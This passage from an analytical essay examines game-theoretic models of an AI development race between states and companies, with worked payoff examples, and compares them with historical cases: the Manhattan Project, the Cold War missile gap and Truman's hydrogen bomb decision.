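- Technological uncertainty makes it less certain that the more capable side will win.

If a state wins by racing, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose *C*. Roussel and colleagues based this informed guess on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome that bad. If a state wins while pausing, there is no such risk. "Pausing" here is closer to building as slowly as safety requires, since one of two pausing states still gets superintelligence in the end.

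Four situations can result. In "safe harmony", both states pause. In "preemption", both race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one version of this. The "trust" situation is the trust game. In "subversion", the frontrunner pauses for fear of a catastrophe, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the rational choice depends on *C*. Suppose the two states are equally capable, *W* is 1, and a racer beats a pauser 90 per cent of the time.

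If the rival pauses:

- Pausing gives an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5.
- Racing gives 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) = 0.765 − 0.135*C*.
- Racing is better if *C* is below about 2 (0.265 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 1.96).

If the rival races:

- Racing gives (0.5 × 0.85) − 0.15*C* = 0.425 − 0.15*C*.
- Pausing gives 0.1 − (0.9 × 0.15*C*) = 0.1 − 0.135*C*.
- Racing is better if *C* is below about 22 (0.325 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 21.7).

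So if *C* is below about 2, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 2 and 22, they are in a trust game. Above about 22, pausing is the better choice even if the rival races. The table gives one value from each range.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Rival pauses: we pause / we race | Rival races: we pause / we race | Best choice |
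|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.63 | −0.035 / 0.275 | Race |
| 5 | 0.5 / 0.09 | −0.575 / −0.325 | Do what the rival does |
| 30 | 0.5 / −3.285 | −3.95 / −4.075 | Pause |

Losing to a safe rival is worth 0 in this example, so a *C* of 2 means the gap between losing and a catastrophe is twice the gap between winning and losing. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be about as bad as human extinction has a *C* near zero and should race, while someone who thinks extinction would be fifty times worse should pause even if China doesn't.

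Pausing against a racer is justified only if *C* is large, because the pauser still bears nearly all the same risk. The racer will probably win anyway, so pausing only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to 13.5 per cent, while the pauser's chance of a safe win falls from 42.5 per cent to 10 per cent. Pausing is much easier to justify when the other side also pauses, since it removes the whole 13.5 per cent risk that racing would have created.

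In the trust game, the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to pause. With these numbers, a state should pause if it puts that chance above 67 per cent when *C* is 3, 38 per cent when *C* is 5, and 14 per cent when *C* is 10. The more a government fears losing control of AI, the less it needs to trust its rival for pausing to be rational.

The figure of 22 also depends heavily on how much speed a racer gains. By the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, the threshold is about 9 if a racer beats a pauser 82 per cent of the time, and only about 2 if the racer wins 68 per cent of the time. Advocates of racing who say that a pause would hand victory to the rival are assuming that the racer wins close to 100 per cent of the time.

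A large lead also changes the result. Suppose a leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, but a laggard could even the odds by racing while the leader pauses. The leader should pause even against a racing laggard once *C* is above about 3.5, because pausing halves the risk of catastrophe and still leaves it an even chance of winning. The laggard should stop racing against a pausing leader once *C* is above about 4.3. Between those values the result is subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 4.3 both states pause without needing to trust each other, whereas equal rivals do not reach that point until *C* is about 22. Roussel and colleagues likewise found that states are most tempted to race when they are closely matched.

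### Can a worse catastrophe fail to deter anyone?

Suppose a racer always beats a pauser. Against a racer, pausing is then worth −0.15*C* and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is, because both options carry the same risk.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, reaches this conclusion for the decision to deploy AGI. The player who deploys first pays a cost *I* and has a probability *π* of keeping the AI under control, in which case it wins a prize worth *V*. If control fails, everyone suffers a loss *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

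- Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The loss *D* appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. For example, if *π* = 0.85, *V* = 2, *I* = 1 and *D* = 10, deploying first is worth −0.8 and following is worth −1.5, so deploying first is the smaller loss. If *D* rises to 100, the payoffs become −14.3 and −15, and the difference is still 0.7. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region", and shows that this region grows as *D* grows. Tan also predicts that a disaster short of extinction would not slow the race, since it would leave the winner's prize intact.

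The calculation is correct, but it assumes that somebody will deploy. If neither player did, each would get 0, which is better than −0.8. In the example, a player who could count on the rival to wait would therefore wait too, so this is a trust game in which the players already assume they cannot trust each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, found that restraint can be stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they model the period before a race begins, whereas his players are already in one and expect their opponent to accelerate. This fairly describes how a race feels to the people in it, but it does not show that their expectation is right. Tan accepts that a leader who could reliably see that its rival was far from deploying would weigh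 the costs again and put safety first.

Tan's most uncomfortable result is that builders who think they are more careful than their rivals have more reason to hurry as *D* grows. *D* no longer cancels for them, because the value of going first rises by *D* multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of keeping control. If a company thinks it is five percentage points more likely than its rival to keep control, this "saviour premium" is 0.5 when *D* is 10 and 5 when *D* is 100. The people who most fear a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than the other side. Rivals can easily all believe they are the safer side, even though they cannot all be right.

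Sharing the prize would weaken the motive to be first. In Tan's model, that motive disappears if the follower is sure to get half the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a milder version, in which companies promise to donate much of any enormous profits from AI. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a promise has the same effect as lowering enmity, so the winner can be more careful. But the company has to keep its promise after it has won, when it may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

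### What happens if the leader slows down?

Tan's players make one final decision, so neither can respond to the other's restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that see each other's progress and can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the more capable company is beyond what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

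The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. If the risk is low, the companies race and cannot sustain pacing, a joint slowdown to the speed of safety research. If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria.

The middle range exists because slowing down alone costs a company more than slowing down together. In a joint slowdown, each company gives up some growth but also loses less business to its rival's improving AI, while a company that slows down alone gives up the growth without that benefit. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. Pacing becomes possible when the effective rate of disaster from racing reaches (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5.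 Racing remains an equilibrium until that rate passes (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1.

They then set the rate at 0.9 and consider a leader that is slightly ahead and has just reached the limit of what is safe. The leader slows to the speed of safety research, while its rival keeps racing until it catches up. In the pacing equilibrium, the rival then slows down too instead of overtaking the leader, and both companies stay safe from then on.

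If the rival always races, a leader that slows down gets a short period of safety and then has to start racing again without its lead. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races straight away. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make a company that cares only about profit race. A race can therefore continue even though both companies would be better off pacing, because each is responding sensibly to a rival that it expects never to slow down.

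A leader can start a joint slowdown by going first, but only if its rival will stop once it catches up. If AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader loses too much by waiting, so it races on even in the equilibrium that would otherwise lead to pacing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but in one version of the model, perpetual racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

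Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a company could race for months before its rival found out. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in the middle range of risk, pacing is sustainable only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough. This is a reason to let outsiders see unreleased models, and it makes verification central to any agreement.

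### Racing and merely hurrying

All these calculations concern what it would be sensible to do, which may not be what people are doing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) points out that many people building AI very fast does not mean that speed serves their interests. Grace imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. An onlooker might think it was a chess tournament, but the players have misunderstood how to win.

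In the title's image, several cities each hurry to drag a huge wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and the other cities' hurry does not show that it is wise to bring one in. In an earlier essay for TIME in 2023, Grace wrote that the winner of an AI race may be "advanced AI itself", and compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them decides to sprint, thinking that Bob might otherwise sprint and would be less careful, which is an everyday example of Tan's saviour premium.

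Grace is right that the behaviour of rivals is poor evidence about the payoffs. Companies might hurry because their investors want them to, or because everyone else is hurrying. But if *C* is 5 in the example above, a state that is sure its rival will race should race too, even if the rival is racing by mistake. Grace's objection is stronger against the claim that talking is pointless, because a rival that has misjudged its own interests might change its mind, while one in a true prisoner's dilemma has good reason to ignore arguments for restraint.

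### What the models cannot establish

The results of these calculations depend on their inputs, and nobody has measured the important ones. In the simplified example, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing was the better reply to a pausing rival if *C* was below about 2. If only the risk changed, that limit would be about 8 at 5 per cent and about 0.5 at 30 per cent. Well-informed people's estimates of the risk span that whole range, so they could agree on the mathematics and still disagree about whether to race.

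Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a pause more attractive. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and government measures such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. This is fairly weak evidence about what governments would sacrifice in a race. The Trump administration revoked that order in January 2025, and voters who think AI is dangerous may still not want to lose to China. Two of the paper's seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it can be built safely.

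The models also simplify the players. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor, but a president may care more about the next election than the next decade. They note that more countries could join the race, that a loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, and that a state could continue with more safety instead of pausing completely. They also assume that a catastrophe would harm both states equally and that both know how much. Washington and Beijing may disagree about how bad it would be, and each may be wrong about what the other believes.

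Finally, these models include only the players' own payoffs. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose their profits in a disaster and do not count any other harm. Even in Tan's model, where each player counts its own full share of the ruin, deployment comes earlier than is best for the two players together, because each ignores the other's loss. The model also leaves out losses to everyone else.

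## Did fear of a rival justify the atomic bomb and the missile build-up?

A government has to find out whether it has a rival at all, which a game theorist can assume. The United States made two famous mistakes about this. In the 1940s its scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had decided against a serious attempt. In the late 1950s its intelligence agencies forecast hundreds of long-range Soviet missiles when the Soviet Union had only a handful. Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that the bomb project and the missile build-up mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner.

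Belfield is largely right about the mistakes. But whether people had good reason to build the bomb depends on what they could know at the time, and that changed a good deal between 1939 and 1945.

### From a warning to a crash programme

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), Szilard most likely wrote the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 and later called "the greatest mistake" of his life.

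In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) asked for much less than the crash programme the letter is often remembered as proposing. He wanted someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore, and find money if university budgets ran short. He mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph, where he noted that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized and that scientists in Berlin were repeating some of the American work. These were only hints, but they were enough to justify a few cheap steps, because the United States would have lost very little if Germany had turned out to have no interest in uranium.

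Seven months later, two refugee physicists in Birmingham argued for going much further. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, told the British government that a bomb containing at most a few pounds of separated uranium could probably destroy the centre of a big city. They had no evidence that Germany was working on one, and thought it quite possible that nobody there had had the idea. But the theory had been published, and a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice. They argued that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Separating the uranium would take several months even if all went well, so it would be too late to start once Britain knew that Germany had the weapon.

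This reasoning resembles the case for buying insurance. It applies even if a rival is only possible, provided that a warning would come too late and that being late would do far more harm than a wasted effort. This was reasonable in the spring of 1940. Frisch and Peierls also suggested checking on Germany by watching the Czechoslovak mines and finding out what the chemist Klaus Clusius was doing, since he would probably run the plant. They doubted that Britain could use the bomb, because it would kill so many civilians. They did not discuss whether a counter-threat would deter Hitler, or what evidence should make Britain stop.

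Roosevelt approved the American programme on 9 October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which at its peak took 0.4 per cent of the country's annual economic output. A commitment of that size needed a stronger justification than Einstein's modest requests did. By the time Roosevelt approved it, Germany had conquered much of Europe and had a uranium project with first-rate physicists such as Werner Heisenberg. In *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, the historian Wellerstein (2015) considers fears of a German bomb arguably reasonable until 1942, because the two countries were in similar positions.

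In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who led bomb research in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany, and the warning helped his case for a faster programme, though Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine. At about the same time, Germany's leaders decided against a large programme. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Heisenberg also could not promise that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

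Compton correctly believed that the Germans understood the physics, but he misjudged what they would do with it. The Germans misjudged their rival too. Three years before Hiroshima, they thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed, so a German official who asked whether there was a real rival would have answered no.

### When did the reason run out?

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Its officers could easily account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of industrial work on the necessary scale. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he would not treat the question as settled until someone had explained the reports that Germany had enough raw material and that its scientists had taken an early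 interest.

A long search that finds nothing is evidence too. Suppose an official put the chance of a German crash programme at 30 per cent at the end of 1942, and thought that a year of spying would uncover such a programme 80 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented.) After a year without any sign, the chance should fall to about 8 per cent:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

A second year like the first would bring the chance below 2 per cent. An 8 per cent chance of Hitler having the bomb was still a good reason to carry on, so Groves's decision in January 1944 was defensible, but his standard was not, because some doubt would remain until Germany surrendered. Michael Kuiken's advice to assume that China is about to surprise the United States has the same flaw.

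Other officials changed their minds sooner. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told several members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. In June he told some of them that it *had been* in one. In late November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed Allied troops into German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. His team confirmed this in the spring of 1945, and Germany surrendered that May.

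The case for building a bomb to deter Germany was therefore strong in 1941, fairly weak by the end of 1944, and gone three months before the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan had no serious nuclear programme to deter. People have defended the bombings by arguing that they ended the war sooner and saved lives, but that is a separate argument that needs evidence about Japan. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, recognised the difference in June 1943, when he told Roosevelt that their point of view would shift if they had Japan in mind. In Wellerstein's account, the bomb gradually changed from a deterrent into a first-strike weapon against a country that had no bomb.

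### Why Rotblat left and almost nobody else did

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005), Rotblat said he started because he had convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb. He never envisaged using one, "not even against the Germans". In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989), he described months of doubt, which ended when Germany overran Poland.

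Rotblat's doubts returned at Los Alamos. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of soldiers a day fighting Germany. He also saw how much labour and money the Americans needed, and doubted that Germany could manage the same in the middle of a war. According to his recollections in *Joseph Rotblat*, he stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. When James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October that Germany was not working on a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave.

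Security officers then accused Rotblat, in a thick file, of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the file's details were false, but the chief of intelligence still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. His official reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, which was partly true.

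Rotblat later described his colleagues' reasons for staying. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations would prove right, and would wait until after the test to discuss how the bomb should be used. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists had a social conscience, but that most scientists on the project were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

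Pablo, a reader who replied to Belfield's essay, sees a second danger, which is that people may start a project because they have misjudged a rival and then be too invested to stop when they learn the truth. He adds that Rotblat's colleagues had the same information, though in 1944 most of them had not heard what Chadwick had told Rotblat. But everyone at Los Alamos knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and the work went on. In July, Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, but the petition never reached him.

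By then the project could continue without the fear of Germany that had started it. Scientists who had stopped worrying about Germany could find other reasons to carry on, such as Japan, the Soviet Union or the physics, and all the people and factories were already in place. The bomb outlasted the conflict that prompted it, as John Forge warns that weapons do, and its builders should have considered its later uses when they decided to begin.

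### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Six weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. An American missile test had failed in June.

On 7 November 1957, the Security Resources Panel, a group of experts under H. Rowan Gaither, sent President Eisenhower *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age*, or the Gaither Report. In the text that the Joint Committee on Defense Production later reprinted, the panel warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might leave America's nuclear bombers "almost completely vulnerable" on the ground. If the Soviet Union could destroy the bombers before they took off, it might attack, or threaten to, without fear of retaliation. The panel also wanted early warning of an attack and bombers ready to take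 off within 7 to 22 minutes. These measures would have protected the deterrent without extra missiles, though keeping bombers on alert brings dangers of its own.

The forecasts that followed were based on little evidence. In August 1958, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would probably have 500 ICBMs by 1962, and possibly by 1961 (CIA, 1959). That November, a CIA review (CIA, 1958) described 500 as an arbitrary number that did not represent a Soviet goal, and called the threat so far "largely psychological".

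The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to make the missile gap seem real. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, found that analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. In August a panel of outside experts noted that there had been 25 Soviet test flights, fewer than the 30 to 40 they had expected by then. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was working at a deliberate pace. The agencies agreed, but they went on forecasting hundreds of missiles. The table compares their February 1960 estimate with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

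| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, but the one for mid-1963 was only four or five times too high. The Soviet Union did build up its missile force, but later and more slowly than the agencies expected.

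Self-interest explains part of the error. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Bird and Bird say in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that each service's estimates reflected its belief that the figures would affect its share of the budget. But even the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, more than ten times the actual number. In August 1960 the agencies still had not identified any operational launch site. The Army's intelligence chief objected in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* that his colleagues were dismissing this negative evidence, which led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

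Better evidence arrived that same month, when the first fully successful American spy satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev had been bluffing. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, where he and a colleague had declined the pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it. He remembered the new estimate as "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. Belfield repeats Ellsberg's figure and dates the discovery to June 1961, but according to Gresham, the June estimate was still 50 to 100. Later analysis established the figure of four. This correction does little to justify the fear of a missile gap, since the United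 States was ahead even if the Soviet Union had 25.

Ellsberg also concluded that a government bent on world conquest would have built many more missiles while it had the chance. That is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. In the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies said the number was small mainly because the missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely. They thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to wait for a better model, and still wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. The agencies also counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The Soviet Union was a well-armed rival, but it did not have the lead in long-range missiles that Americans were hurrying to overcome.

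### Did the fear bring the weapons forward?

Belfield suggests that fear of Germany brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps ten years. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious programme during the war, and the United States would have found it hard to justify the expense in peacetime. Belfield adds that the prospects for international control might have been much better if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

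This is a conjecture, as Belfield recognises. The physics was public by 1939, and British scientists had made their own case for a bomb before Roosevelt approved the American one. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union would have had reason to fear each other. A ten-year delay would have required every capable government to refrain from pursuing a bomb until the late 1940s or later, and Stalin might have got one first. A delay of two or three years seems easier to defend, though nobody can test that either.

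Belfield estimates about five years for ICBMs, because the Soviet build-up began roughly that much later than the American one. But the United States was already testing an ICBM in June 1957, before Sputnik and the Gaither Report, so the missile gap cannot have started the programme. It probably affected the speed and size of the build-up. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Belfield says the United States did not slow its work on ICBMs between 1960 and 1962, even as the gap disappeared.

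The Manhattan Project began out of fear of Germany, but it also helped the Soviet Union build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the same British team as Rotblat, passed details of the bomb to Soviet intelligence while security officers were compiling their false file on Rotblat. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, years before American officials expected it. Belfield thinks it could catch up in four years only because of massive espionage. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that spying saved only a year or two. But that estimate leaves out the effect of the American example, since Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima had shown that it worked.

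Frisch and Peierls saw a version of this danger in 1940, when they urged secrecy in case a rumour gave a German scientist the idea. Secrecy kept the work from Germany but not from the Soviet Union, an ally that would soon become an adversary. A builder who compares the risks with only the current enemy in mind can easily overlook the next one.

### The security dilemma

The missile build-up shows another way that building weapons can strengthen a rival. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm in reply, even if neither side wants war. The American build-up was a response to Soviet missiles that did not exist, but Moscow saw it as a threat.

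In March 1963, American analysts saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). That assessment soon proved wrong. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* found that forecasts in the 1960s were too low by about as many launchers as earlier forecasts had been too high, though the error was a much smaller share of the total. Analysts had failed to see what Soviet leaders would sacrifice "to match or exceed" American missile deployments. The United States had helped to cause the Soviet build-up that its analysts underestimated, though Soviet leaders had wanted a large force anyway.

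Khrushchev was also partly responsible for the American build-up. In a security dilemma, a state usually looks more threatening than it means to, but Khrushchev wanted to look threatening and had too few missiles to back up his boasts. Those boasts helped advocates in Washington win the case for a build-up, and the Soviet Union fell further behind.

Belfield gives the "bomber gap" as another example. Between 1954 and 1957 American agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had about 30 M-4 bombers, which could not reach the continental United States.

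### A reasonable bet can lose

Buying home insurance isn't foolish just because the house never burns down. Christian, one of Belfield's readers, similarly replied that the atomic scientists made the right decision given their uncertainty, and suspected hindsight bias. Belfield largely agrees, and had already called them "arguably right, ex ante" to take part in a project to deter Germany.

Another reader, Stefan, objected that the essay's two main cases support the same lesson, while it only briefly mentions cases of underestimation. Belfield answered that the essay was a cautionary tale and did not try to show which mistake is more common. That is fair, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the essay. A rule of assuming that rivals are not racing would have failed for Germany, which dismissed the American bomb, and for the United States, which was surprised by the Soviet one.

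On the evidence available at the time, the answer differs for the bomb and the missiles. In 1941 Germany was winning the war and had the scientists to build a bomb, and the Allies had no reliable way to find out what those scientists were doing. Starting the Manhattan Project was therefore reasonable, although it proved unnecessary for countering a German bomb. Continuing after Germany surrendered in May 1945 needed a new justification, and most of the project's scientists did not look for one before the bomb was tested.

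The missile build-up was harder to defend, even before the satellite pictures. Some response made sense in late 1957, when the Soviet Union had a working ICBM and the United States did not. By August 1959 the agencies knew that Soviet tests were well behind the pace a crash programme would need. The United States also had ways to make its bombers less vulnerable, however many missiles the Soviet Union had. From September 1961 it could still argue for more missiles as a precaution against the next Soviet model, but it could no longer argue that it was behind.

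In both cases the government was slow to pay for information that would have cost very little compared with the weapons. In his alarmed memo of June 1942, Compton asked for more intelligence on Germany, but Groves did not set up a dedicated group until late 1943. In early 1960, according to Parkinson and Potter, only 10 to 12 full-time CIA analysts were trying to locate Soviet ICBMs. Their head said they could not get through all the material they already had, though he doubted that doubling or tripling their number would speed up progress much in the next year or two. Eisenhower had stopped the U-2 flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. Once satellites were passing over the Soviet Union regularly, they settled the question in about a year.

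## What do the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons show about holding back?

American officials could count Soviet missiles in satellite photographs, but they could not know what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had built fewer. People who make the arms-race argument usually assume that the rival would continue even if their own side held back. Two American presidents had to decide whether to hold back without knowing how rivals would respond. In 1950 Harry Truman rejected advice not to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1969 Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same.

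### The advice of October 1949

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly on atomic bombs. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme, urged the others to make a "quantum jump" to a bomb called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Designers could make it as powerful as they liked by adding deuterium, as long as the bomb could still be delivered.

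The commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members attended. All eight opposed the effort, although they gave it a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. A bomb that could devastate hundreds of square miles was of little use except against civilians, and six of the members warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide".

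The advisers supported other nuclear weapons. They wanted more plutonium and uranium, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continued work on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion makes an atomic explosion more efficient. They disagreed about what the United States should promise. The majority of six, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super and hoped other countries would follow. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted Truman to call the weapon wrong and invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop it.

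The majority's promise would have bound the United States whatever Stalin did, while the Fermi-Rabi proposal would have asked him to join the promise and let the United States reconsider if he refused or cheated. Oppenheimer later made the majority's position sound less absolute. At his 1954 security hearing, quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said the members had told the commission that their opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". But he also admitted that they had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort.

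### Why the advisers thought they could wait

The first reason was that the United States already had a deterrent. The majority wrote that if the Soviet Union used a Super, reprisals with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". The threat of larger bombs is unlikely to stop a government that would risk losing its cities to atomic bombs.

The second was that the United States would probably have warning. The advisers knew of no experiment short of a full test that would show whether a design worked, and the United States had just detected a Soviet atomic test from far away. Fermi and Rabi therefore thought a pledge could work without inspectors, since a country that broke it would have to set off a bomb that others could detect. The United States would then have time to respond. The physicist Herbert York pointed out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*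 (1975) that getting from a first test to a large number of weapons usually takes several years.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviet Union was bound to build one eventually. They said holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. Surrender seems far-fetched, because the United States could still have destroyed Soviet cities. The worry about status is harder to dismiss, because a larger Soviet bomb might have frightened allies and voters even if it added little to what the Soviet Union could do.

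### "Can the Russians do it?"

The commissioners split three to two against the Super, so Truman turned to Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described what followed in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. On 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes, the three advisers recommended that Truman go ahead. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?", and when they nodded, he said, "we have no choice."

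A yes to Truman's question meets only the first of the five conditions. Bundy thought that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but that his advisers should have offered a third: proposing a ban on thermonuclear tests. The United States could have policed the ban from outside Soviet territory while its scientists continued their theoretical work. Bundy found no record that anyone had asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further.

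Secrecy made it hard to judge whether the United States could safely delay the hydrogen bomb. George Kennan, Secretary of State Dean Acheson's senior adviser on the question, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had, and never asked. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, the wartime science chief, urged Acheson to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before the first hydrogen bomb test, but by then the programme had too much momentum.

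The main tests came in this order:

| Date | Country | Yield (millions of tons of TNT) | Type of bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States ("Mike") | 10 | First true hydrogen bomb, too heavy to be a practical weapon |
| November 1952 | United States ("King") | 0.5 | Very large atomic bomb, with no fusion |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union ("Joe-4") | 0.4 | Partly fusion, with a design that could not reach millions of tons |
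| March 1954 | United States ("Bravo") | 15 | Hydrogen bomb of a design that aircraft could carry |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb |

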